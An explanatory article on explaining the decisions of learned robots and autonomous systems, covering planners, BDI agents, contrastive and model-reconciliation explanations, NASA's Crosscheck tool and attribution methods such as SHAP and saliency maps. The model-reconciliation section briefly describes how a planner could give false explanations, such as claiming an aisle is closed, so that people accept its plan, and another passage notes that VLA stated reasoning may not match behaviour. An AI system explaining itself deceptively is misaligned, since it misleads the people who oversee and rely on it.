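# Explaining the decisions of machine-learning-controlled robots and autonomous systems

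## Robot decisions and the questions people ask about them

Autonomous robots, including driverless cars, warehouse vehicles and some household robots, sense their surroundings, choose actions and carry them out without a person approving each step. In older robots, engineers wrote the rules that turned sensor readings into movement, so anyone with the program could look up the reason for a decision. Many newer robots use a neural network, trained on examples or by trial and error, for some or all of this work. The network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and people cannot tell from reading them why the robot acted as it did. Explainable robotics is the field that tries to explain these decisions, for instance through answers in words or logs that people can review afterwards.

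A simple example shows most of the difficulties of explaining a robot's decisions. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) tests TRACE, a framework for recording robot decisions, on a simulated mobile robot in a 50 m by 30 m warehouse. The robot makes ten navigation decisions a second, and at one of them it stops when its sensors detect a worker 1.5 m away. A separate scenario simulates a forklift on a collision course. If both happened together, the robot might look the same on video as when it stopped with only the worker nearby. But the stop would have two possible reasons, each perhaps enough by itself, and standing still might no longer be safe.

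### How the stop comes about

In a modular pipeline, separate components handle different parts of the decision. In the perception stage, a laser scanner returns a cloud of points, software groups neighbouring points into a cluster, and a classifier labels the cluster "pedestrian" and estimates its distance. A belief component combines this with earlier readings into a running probabilistic estimate of the surroundings, including things no sensor measures directly, such as where the worker is heading. A planner scores the available actions against the robot's task and its safety limits, and a controller turns the chosen action into commands for the motors and brakes. Temel's simulated robot follows roughly this pattern. Its planner selected a stop at a collision risk of 0.70. It would have slowed instead if the distance had been 2 m or more, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

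In this design, people can read the named quantities that one component passes to the next, but not the workings of any component that is itself a neural network. The log shows the label "pedestrian" but not what in the point cloud led to it. If the classifier mistakes a stack of boxes for a person, the robot stops unnecessarily even if every later step works perfectly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, count this cascading of errors among the main weaknesses of pipelines. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers may also tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to what the planner needs, so the module can pass on the wrong information even when its output is clearly labelled.

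A policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. An end-to-end learned policy replaces the chain with one trained mapping from camera images or other sensor data to steering and speed commands, or to a short list of points to drive through. Developers train it by imitation, on recordings of expert behaviour, or by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. In the warehouse, the stop would appear as a commanded speed of zero. No part of the network has to correspond to "worker" or "1.5 m". It may have learned to stop for people, or for the reflective vests that people in the training data happened to wear, and nobody could tell which from this one stop. This is why the source of an error is often hard to identify, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes. *Continuous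 Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) states that end-to-end policies without language offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning.

Describing an end-to-end driving system as a single opaque model is now somewhat outdated. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses "end-to-end" for systems whose learned parts share training objectives built around the final driving behaviour. Such a system may still produce detected objects or predicted paths before its final command, but a reader cannot assume that the later layers use those outputs as a planner would.

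A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a network that developers have already trained on images and text, and adds a part that produces movement. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

where *x* is everything the system receives at time *t* (images, an instruction such as "take the pallet to bay four", the state of its own body or wheels), *F* is the vision-language backbone with parameters θ, *H* is the action head and *a* is the resulting action. Some heads write the action out as text, some compute numbers directly, and some score a set of candidate paths. Others begin with noise. In the robot architecture that *DiMaS* (2026) takes as typical, the head draws random numbers and refines them over *M* steps,

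$$a_{m+1} = a_m + \tfrac{1}{M}\, f_A(a_m, m, f_V(x))$$

until they amount to a short run of joint movements. Here *f_V(x)* is the backbone's internal representation of the scene and *f_A* the network that does the refining.

In the formula, the action network receives *f_V(x)*, a block of numbers that an investigator can't read as a sentence. The backbone can also produce sentences, and might well produce "a worker is close, so stop", but that sentence may not have played any part in the stop. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) warns that a VLA's stated reasoning can be plausible while only loosely tied to its behaviour, and there are tests for this. Hu and colleagues see more promise in dual-system designs, in which the backbone works slowly and passes guidance to a separate, faster planner. If that guidance is text, an investigator can read what the planner received,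 though not how the backbone arrived at it.

An autonomous laboratory uses machines like these in a longer loop. Software proposes an experiment, a robot executes it, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model and proposes again. In a common version, the model predicts the outcomes of untried experiments, with an uncertainty for each, and a formula called an acquisition function uses those predictions to rank the experiments. The learned model can be impossible to interpret, and so can the robot's perception of whether, say, a vial is full. The loop's history also makes its decisions harder to explain. The fortieth experiment depends on the model as it stood after thirty-nine results, and the next update overwrites that model unless someone has saved it. One misread measurement early on can skew every later choice of experiment. The tracing framework in *Open, Reproducible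 and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) addresses part of this problem by storing, alongside sensor data and robot commands, the software's confidence about each object and the reason it used one perception method over another.

### Who is asking

Back in the warehouse, a stopped robot is blocking an aisle. The operator first wants to know what it is doing, whether it will start again by itself, and whether someone needs to walk over there. After that, she might ask why it stopped when it could have slowed down.

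There is some evidence that this order is typical. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done. Questions beginning with "why", which most research on explainable robotics addresses, made up 9.8% and had the second-lowest average importance rating. People rated questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong, and how it made sure its actions were correct, as the most important, although they asked them less often. Novices asked more about simple facts. The videos came from public demonstrations and averaged about 35 seconds, and only a few of the written reports described failures, so participants were mostly responding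 to robots that succeeded. "Why" questions probably matter more to someone whose aisle is blocked by a robot, and much more to someone who is hurt by one.

The worker is a bystander who did not choose to deal with the robot and has no screen to consult. She wants to know whether it has detected her and what it will do if she steps forward. If she isn't told, she will guess. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Agents and Robots* that people readily attribute beliefs and intentions to machines, and that the explanations they make up may be wrong in ways that put them at risk. Suppose, for example, that the robot stopped for the forklift and its classifier missed her. She sees it halt in front of her, concludes that it stops for people, and steps out more confidently next time.

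An accident investigator needs to reconstruct the sequence of events. In Temel's motivating example, a robot stops unexpectedly and a worker collides with it. The investigator needs to know whether the sensors first detected her at 1.5 m, or detected her at 4 m and the planner carried on. The investigator also needs to know which other actions the planner considered and, because the forklift was in the scene, whether the robot would have stopped if the worker had not been there.

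A regulator treats one stop as a sample of how robots of this type behave. She needs to know whether they stop when they should in all the warehouses where someone might install them, and what evidence the manufacturer has for that. A scientist studying how close robots let people come might record the same stop as one row in her data. She needs to know whether "1.5 m" is a measurement or a model's estimate, whether the same software version produced the other rows, and whether another group could repeat the run. If the robot was carrying samples between two instruments, she also needs to know how long the samples sat on the stopped robot.

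Engineers have tried to write these differences into a standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft that sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, but not for scientists. Because each group has its own scale, a robot can score well for investigators and badly for bystanders. The first requirement for bystanders is that nobody should mistake the machine for anything other than an autonomous system. Certifiers start with documents that show how the manufacturer tested the machine, and at higher levels may need source code and, for learning systems, the origin of the training data. Investigators need a record of the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, of the internal decision process, so Winfield and colleagues want robots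 to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has since ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

The questions also differ in the knowledge needed to answer them. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) arrange them by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: seeing, doing and imagining. Answering "What is it doing?" and "Why is it going to do that?" requires a model of the effects of actions. "Why did it stop instead of slowing down?" is one level higher because the answer is partly about something that never happened.

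### A prediction, or behaviour over time

Much of explainable AI was developed for single predictions, such as an image label or a suggested diagnosis, and explains them by identifying the parts of the input that influenced them. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) calls this data-driven explainability and distinguishes it from goal-driven explainability, which concerns machines that act on their own among people. In the paper's example, a user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry although the drinks should be in the refrigerator. A list of influential pixels would not help the user, who wants to know that his younger brother drank the cold one that morning and that the robot will pour a warm one over ice. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sakai and Nagai divide "why" into "how come?", which is answered here by what the brother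 did, and "what for?", which is answered by a purpose.

In the warehouse example, a data-driven explanation shows an engineer which laser returns produced the label "pedestrian". A goal-driven explanation shows the operator that the robot is on its way to bay four, is letting someone pass and will then continue. The goal-driven explanation covers a period of time. Temel similarly argues against explaining outputs one at a time, because a robot's decisions depend on one another and separate explanations miss those connections.

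Sakai and Nagai exclude data-driven methods from their survey because they regard them as debugging tools for experts. This distinction seems too sharp for robots with learned perception. Suppose a robot stops because its classifier mistakes a forklift for a person. "It stopped to let someone pass" correctly describes the planner's reason, but only an explanation of the classifier's prediction will expose the error.

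Some machines, by contrast, have no explicit goal to report. In *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2023) distinguish deliberative agents, which plan with a model of the world, from reactive agents, which respond to each stimulus without one, and from hybrids of the two. A pipeline with a planner is deliberative in this sense, while many end-to-end policies are closer to reactive. When such a policy stops a robot, the purpose of stopping may belong to the people who designed the policy's training. Sakai and Nagai concede a similar point about reinforcement learning, where often the only available reason for an action is that it should maximise total reward.

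### Added afterwards or built in

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post hoc explanation comes from a method added to a finished system. The method might, for instance, vary the inputs, measure how the output changes and infer which inputs mattered. Sado and colleagues note that such methods need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision, whereas a transparent system exposes every step. Post hoc methods can work on robots already in service without changing the policy. But this also means the robot behaves the same whether the explanation is right or wrong, so errors can go unnoticed.

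Readability by design means that the decision passes through something a person can read, such as the planner's 2 m limit. The usual objection is that this reduces performance. Temel notes that controllers written as readable programs typically lose some of the performance that made neural networks attractive.

Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, offer a partial counterexample. They note that a robot arm's movement alone does not show why it was made, since the same displacement may be a normal approach, a correction after a missed grasp or wavering. Their VLA therefore outputs three further signals at every step: an estimate of task progress, the motion up to the next meaningful event (such as closing the gripper), and a variance that indicates how reliable the current command is. The progress estimate feeds the event prediction, and both feed the action. In a controlled comparison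 on five simulated tasks, the model succeeded 63.6% of the time without the signals, 72.8% when they were added only after the main training, and 79.6% when they were trained with the actions from the start.

A readable signal can help a robot work better, at least in these tasks. The comparison measured task success, not whether anyone understood the robot more accurately. Most of the model's roughly six billion parameters remain as opaque as before, so only a few points in the model are readable. If the predicted event points at the wrong object, that suggests the robot selected the wrong subgoal, but Lou and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that needs an intervention experiment to confirm.

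### What to demand of an explanation

An explanation should be understandable to the person who asked for it. "Cluster, pedestrian, 1.5 m, risk 0.70, stop" may suit an investigator but is no use to the worker, who would be helped more by a light that means "I have detected you". P7001's definition of transparency requires information to be meaningful to the recipient in its form, honest, and relevant to the causes of the action.

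Those last two conditions come close to faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. "It stopped because you were close" is easy to understand and plausible, but it is false if the forklift triggered the stop. Language models increase the risk of plausible but false explanations because they produce fluent answers with or without evidence. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model answering questions for a robot might make up the answers if it has no access to logs of what the robot did.

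Completeness means that nothing the asker needs is missing. It conflicts with understandability because, as Sakai and Nagai note, a full account of a robot's actions would far exceed what a user could take in. A record with every field filled in can still lack something the asker needs, such as the presence of a forklift that the robot's sensors missed.

An explanation should also help people act better, so that an operator knows whether to restart the robot or a worker knows whether to step forward. People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation does this. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal, who tested whether explanations helped people predict what a system would do and found that the explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped. For robots, Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) reviewed the existing methods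 in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* and found neither an agreed concept of explainability nor a robust procedure for assessing it.

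## Explaining an action by the robot's goals and plans

When a robot uses a planner to choose its actions, its software already holds much of what people ask about: the goal, the information the planner used, and the rules that led from these to the action. An explanation can report these directly, without a second method to infer them. The information is the weak point, since it increasingly comes from neural networks.

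### Reasons and justifications

A reason for an action is the goal, belief and rule that the robot used to select it. A "belief" here is a statement that the software treats as true. In the warehouse, the robot's goal was to reach bay four, and its belief was that a worker stood 1.5 m away. Its rule was to stop, rather than slow down, when the collision risk is high and the distance is under 2 m.

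A justification is an argument that the action was right, so it also has to show that the belief was true and that the rule suited the situation. If a forklift was heading for the robot, "it stopped because a worker was 1.5 m away" might accurately give the reason for a bad decision. A justification can also cite a fact that was not the robot's reason. For example, an engineer might defend the stop on the grounds that the floor ahead was wet, even though the robot had no information about the floor.

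Explaining a robot's action is easily confused with justifying it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes answers about a robot's past actions as justifying its behaviour. The answers in its examples give reasons for what the robot did, but they don't show whether it acted well.

### An agent that stores its reasons

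Luckcuck and colleagues build their design around a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that chooses actions by logical rules. Its beliefs are statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Engineers write plans in advance and specify which events trigger them. The agent picks a plan that fits its beliefs and follows it until new information triggers a different one.

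One example is a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, taking radiation readings at a series of waypoints to check the steel drums. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the sensor software reports an obstacle. The agent adds the belief that the way is blocked, and because the rover must not collide with obstacles, it drops the plan for B and heads for waypoint C. If the operator asks "why did you go to C instead of B?", the agent's history already contains the answer, which is that there was an obstacle between A and B and a rule against hitting it.

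This works only if the history is complete, so the architecture sends all of the system's information to a "central executive", which contains the BDI agent and an Explainer component. Other components may communicate directly only if the central executive receives the same information at the same time. The agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs derived from them, and which plan was triggered and why, so explanations draw on the same beliefs as the decisions.

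The Explainer still has to choose what to mention. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that named the goal. For some actions, though, naming the condition that allowed the action helped more. In one of the studies, the preferred explanations were also longer and more detailed, which may be why participants preferred them.

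The architecture can also explain why the rover can't do something it has not tried. A nuclear inspector might ask "why can't you go to waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. The history has no record of this because the rover never tried. Instead, the Explainer gives the agent the instruction as a "dry run", in which the agent reasons about the move without making it, and then reports the condition that ruled it out. Engineers would probably have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle to allow this.

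Because the agent is made of explicit rules, software can also check it exhaustively before anyone uses it. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest checking, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, though an agent could pass this check and still be in the wrong place.

The agent can explain only its own decisions. The architecture limits neural networks to narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images, and the agent receives only their results. It can therefore explain why it avoided an obstacle, but not why a network classified something as an obstacle. If a learned controller carried out the agent's commands, the agent also could not explain the details of the rover's movements. Luckcuck and colleagues present the architecture as a vision for future work and had not yet implemented it.

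### Why this plan and not another

Many planners search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal efficiently, rather than matching one rule to one event. The reason for any single step is that it belongs to the plan the search returned, which is not much help to an operator who expected something else. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) respond to such an operator by making a new plan that includes her alternative.

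Krarup and colleagues first asked 15 people to question plans from three planning scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and 151 had the form "why A rather than B?" and concerned the plan itself. Wachowiak and colleagues found a much smaller share of "why" questions for household robots, probably because Krarup's participants already knew the goal and the available actions and so had less need to ask what was happening.

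A planning model lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, the actions with their conditions and effects, and a cost to minimise. When a user asks "why not B?", the software turns B into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π:

$$\Pi' = \Pi \times \phi$$

Every plan for the restricted model Π′ is also a plan for the original model Π that satisfies the user's constraint. The original planner can solve Π′ without being changed. A separate program then checks the new plan against Π, and the user sees the original and new plans side by side with their costs. To force an action into the plan, the software adds a marker that only this action can switch on and makes the marker part of the goal.

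In Krarup's running example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. Jerry has to take a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and goes through shelves 4 and 5. The three legs take 5, 1 and 3 minutes, 9 in total. Suppose a user asks why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5. The constraint forbids that drive, so if Jerry still carries the pallet, it has to go the other way round the ring, through shelves 2 and 1. Those legs take 8, 4 and 4 minutes. The answer is that this route takes 16 minutes instead of 9.

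The drawback of an alternative is often harder to see. Early in the original plan, Tom passes shelf 6, where there is a second pallet, and leaves it for Jerry to collect later. A user might ask why Tom doesn't take it. The original plan lasts 20.003 minutes, and the plan in which Tom loads the pallet lasts 23.502. Comparing the two shows that the second takes longer because only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, so Jerry waits at shelf 5 for eleven minutes until Tom has finished at shelf 6.

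Sometimes the planner satisfies the constraint in a useless way. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the new plan took 23.004 minutes and had Tom prepare the shelf, but nobody then used it. They then required the action to contribute to a goal. The resulting plan took 29.003 minutes and had Tom put a pallet on shelf 4, pick it up again and carry on. Neither plan helps the user much in judging whether preparing shelf 4 could have been a good idea.

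A comparison of this kind is closer to a justification of the original plan than to the reason the planner produced it. The planner may never have evaluated B when it made that plan, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't answer questions about the planning process. The comparison shows how B performs by the planner's own standard. Planners often return a valid plan that may not be the best one, so a higher cost only shows that the planner found no lower-cost plan that included B. If the new plan has a lower cost, the user has found an improvement.

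She may also reject the standard used to compare plans. The fastest plan might send robots past a workstation where people dislike being interrupted, and showing her that other plans take longer will not change her mind. She can add constraints until she gets a plan she accepts, but the software cannot detect whether she now understands the original plan or has just given up on it.

### When the listener has a different model

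Users often fail to understand a robot's plan because they don't know something about the robot. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that explaining a plan only in terms of the robot's own model amounts to a soliloquy. Their explanations instead correct the user's model until the plan makes sense in it.

Let $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ be the cost of plan π in model $\mathcal{M}$, and $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot's plan π* is optimal in the robot's model $\mathcal{M}^R$, but not in the human's idea of it, $\mathcal{M}^H$:

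$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}, \qquad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}$$

A complete explanation is a set of changes to $\mathcal{M}^H$ that makes the plan optimal in the resulting model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, so that $C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$. The smallest such set leaves out every difference that doesn't matter for this plan.

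The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot could topple sees tucking as a wasted step. The shortest explanation is the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm. In the warehouse, an operator who wonders why the robot didn't creep past the worker might only need to hear that it isn't allowed to pass a worker at a distance of less than 2 m.

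A short explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. If she later finds out that Fetch must also lower its torso before moving, but not that tucking does this automatically, she would expect a separate crouching step and the plan would look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also compute explanations that stay valid whatever other differences the listener discovers. For Fetch, such an explanation must state both that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

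To find the shortest explanation, their algorithm starts from the human's model and tries corrections taken from the robot's, checking each time whether the plan has become optimal. In test problems about stacking blocks, with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough. In a logistics domain with five differences, the explanation needed four or all five. The search slows down as the models differ more. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

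The more serious difficulty is that the robot needs to know what the listener believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does, and that the listener can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. In practice the robot would have to infer her beliefs from her behaviour or ask her about them. Krarup's method avoids this problem because the user picks the questions, although she and the planner must use the same names for actions and objects. Even with a perfect model of the listener, there may be several equally short explanations, and according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of them more than others.

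The optimality condition doesn't require the corrections to be true. Chakraborti and colleagues add that requirement separately, by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's model, and they point out that without it a planner could produce false explanations. For example, telling the operator that the direct aisle is closed would make a detour look optimal to her whether or not the closure was the robot's reason. Someone who evaluates explanations only by whether people come to accept the plan would not catch this kind of deception.

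### The Perseverance rover

NASA uses tools of this general kind for its Perseverance rover on Mars. Science planners on Earth submit activities, such as drives and measurements, with constraints on when they can happen, and scheduling software assigns the times. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 the mission was using a ground-based scheduler called Copilot in daily operations, along with Crosscheck, a tool that explains Copilot's schedules.

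Crosscheck mainly explains why an activity is missing from the schedule. Users can usually work out for themselves why an activity is in the wrong place, but not why the scheduler left one out, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020). The scheduler, Copilot, places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it, so the cause of an omission may lie many steps earlier.

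Crosscheck first looks for the earliest step at which the activity would have failed. It reruns the scheduler with only the higher-priority half of the activities that came before the missing one. If the missing activity now fits, the step is in the other half. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until one step is left.

It then calculates the times that each constraint allows and looks for the smallest set of constraints with no time in common. For example, an activity might have to start before noon but also wait for another activity that ends at one o'clock. The planners can then extend the permitted hours or move the other activity. The number of combinations could grow exponentially, but in realistic plans the largest conflicting set contained three constraints. If the permitted times overlap, the obstacle is a limit such as battery charge, peak power or the time needed to heat a motor,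 and Crosscheck reports which one.

These explanations are likely to be faithful because Crosscheck gets them by running the scheduler itself. The information on energy is less reliable. When the battery would run too low, Crosscheck lists every earlier activity by how much energy it used, including those that took place before the battery was last full. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, those activities can't have contributed to the shortage, so a science planner might reschedule one of them without fixing the problem.

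The developers held weekly test sessions with the science planners and described the feedback as positive. Users could usually tell what to change from the notes on the failed activity alone. But some terms were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling, and new users needed training. The paper reports no comparison with planners who worked without Crosscheck.

Since October 2023, a planner on the rover itself has been able to revise the schedule, such as when an activity fails or finishes early. It uses the same core algorithm as Copilot. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 257 plans over 429 Martian days by 29 January 2025. It reschedules about 16 times a day on average, and has done so up to 55 times in a day. Because it reschedules so often and the rover can send only a limited amount of data to Earth, the rover sends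 a summary of the schedule. Engineers then use a tool called test_gen to rerun the scheduling code on Earth from the conditions recorded in flight. This recovers the full sequence of steps if the code and the recorded conditions match those on Mars.

This approach suits Perseverance's scheduler because engineers wrote the algorithm, and many of the constraints come from the same people who later ask why an activity is missing. If a neural network supplied the inputs, rerunning the scheduler would reproduce the network's mistakes.

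### A readable plan with a false belief

Suppose a neural network in Krarup's warehouse misclassifies a reflection on the floor as an obstacle between shelves 4 and 5. The planner removes that connection from its model, and Jerry takes the 16-minute route instead of the 9-minute one.

As with the forklift mistaken for a person, the stated reason would be accurate but based on a false belief. A BDI agent's answer, that Jerry believed the short route was blocked, would still be useful because it would lead an engineer to check perception rather than the route planner. If the network had instead missed a real obstacle and Jerry had driven into it, the record would contain no belief about an obstacle at that time, which would also point to a fault in perception.

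Contrastive explanation does worse. If the operator asks why Jerry didn't take the short route, the software adds her constraint to a model in which that route doesn't exist. The planner finds no solution, and Krarup and colleagues don't try to explain unsolvable problems. If the model had treated the obstacle as a delay, the planner would have returned a slow plan, and the comparison would have seemed to justify the detour. The final check wouldn't catch the error either, because it uses the same model.

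Model reconciliation could do harm. The operator is standing in the aisle and can see that it is clear, so her model is right and the robot's is wrong. The algorithm only moves her model towards the robot's, so its explanation would be that the aisle is blocked, and she might believe it if she trusted the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could respond by correcting the robot's model, but their algorithm doesn't determine which model is right.

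Luckcuck and colleagues suggest the most practical remedy in these papers, which is to give the reason together with an image of the supposed obstacle. An operator who sees that the obstacle is only a reflection can then overrule the detour. This works because people are good at recognising obstacles in photographs. It would be harder with the waste-store rover's other reason for changing course, a high radiation reading, which an operator can't check by eye.

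The image shows that the network was wrong, but not why, or whether it will repeat the mistake under another bright lamp. Marfil and colleagues treat such perceptual anomalies as a separate problem, for which a robot may have to recreate the scene in a simulator and vary it until it finds the cause. An engineer with access to the network can also examine which parts of the image led it to report an obstacle.

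## Explaining a learned policy by its inputs, or replacing it with a readable one

Feature attribution is the usual way to find out which parts of an image led a network to report an obstacle. An attribution method scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. The inputs can be pixels, laser returns or detected objects, and the output can be a label, a steering angle or a decision to stop. Attribution requires no explicit goal or plan, so engineers can use it on an end-to-end policy as well as on a single perception network. But the scores can look convincing without reflecting what the network computed. Some researchers therefore study the network's internal activity instead, and others replace the network with a policy that people can read.

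### Dividing a stop between two hazards

Suppose a policy turns the warehouse scene into a stop score between 0 and 1, and the robot stops when the score is at least 0.55. An engineer runs the policy on four versions of the scene and gets these invented scores:

| Scene | Stop score |
|---|---|
| Neither hazard | 0.1 |
| Worker only | 0.7 |
| Forklift only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Together, the two hazards raise the score by 0.7, but it isn't obvious how to divide this increase between them. Adding the worker raises the score by 0.6 if the aisle is empty, but by only 0.2 if the forklift is already there.

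In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) propose a method called SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages an input's contribution over every order in which someone could add the inputs:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

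Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Two hazards have two possible orderings, so each counts for half:

$$\phi_{\text{worker}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-0.6) = 0.4$$

$$\phi_{\text{forklift}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-0.7) = 0.3$$

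These attributions and the 0.1 for an empty aisle add up to 0.8, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that an absent input gets an attribution of zero, and that an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the other inputs. They prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per input, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

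The attributions don't show whether one hazard alone would have stopped the robot, which an accident investigator would want to know. In this example, either would have. Suppose a second policy scores 0.1 with neither hazard, 0.5 with only the worker, 0.4 with only the forklift and 0.8 with both. The attributions are again 0.4 and 0.3, but this robot would have carried on driving if only the worker had been there. Averaging hides this difference, which is one reason why an attribution doesn't establish a cause.

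LIME, an older method, approximates the policy's behaviour near the actual scene with a weighted sum. It removes inputs in various combinations, runs the policy on each altered scene and fits the sum to the results, giving more weight to scenes closer to the real one. If nearly all the weight goes to the closest scenes, LIME gives the worker 0.2 and the forklift 0.1, because removing only the worker lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6 and removing only the forklift lowers it to 0.7.

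Both pairs of numbers are correct. SHAP divides up the whole rise from an empty aisle, while this version of LIME measures what a single removal would change. But an operator who reads "worker: 0.4" on a screen can't tell which of these it means. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's calculation returns the Shapley values with one particular choice of weights. LIME's developers chose its usual weights by rule of thumb, and these give different values.

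All these numbers also depend on how the method removes an input. A network can't process a scene with a part missing, so the method has to fill in something else. For images, LIME replaces a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels, which would turn the worker into a blur of floor colour that may never have appeared in the training data. SHAP is supposed to average over what the missing inputs might have been, given the inputs that remain, but many versions simplify this by assuming that the inputs are independent. Inputs in a warehouse aren't independent. Forklifts usually have drivers, so a method that varies the two separately will test the policy on driverless forklifts.

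The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations and twenty have more than a million, so in practice the software tests only a sample of them. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, this method is mostly useful for explaining decisions afterwards.

### Saliency maps and the tests they failed

A saliency map shows attributions as bright areas on the image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how much the output *S* would change if each pixel *x* changed slightly. This can mislead when the output has levelled off. If the stop score is already close to its maximum, small changes to the worker's pixels barely affect it, although removing her would. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image *b*, which might be completely black, to the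 real one. If *x* now stands for the whole real image, the score for pixel *i* is

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t\,(x-b)\bigr)\,dt$$

where *t* goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image.

Other methods blur a region or mask a detected object and measure how the policy's output changes.

For several years, researchers judged these maps largely by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a more demanding test on image classifiers, replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of what the network relies on should change too.

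When layers of the network were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original.

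In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network then did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced maps that an analyst might have accepted as reasonable, possibly because they mostly trace edges. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which has no access to the network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the maps. In the warehouse, a map could therefore show a crisp outline of the worker even if she had no effect on the network's output.

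Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that Integrated Gradients and several related methods do respond to random weights if the final multiplication by the input is left out, which suggests that the multiplication preserves the outline. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies another method of this type so that most of the outline disappears. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports an objection by Yona and Greenfeld that the test's outcome depends on the images, so nobody should rank saliency methods by it alone. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the test as a necessary condition. A method that fails is no use for debugging a network, but one that passes can still be wrong.

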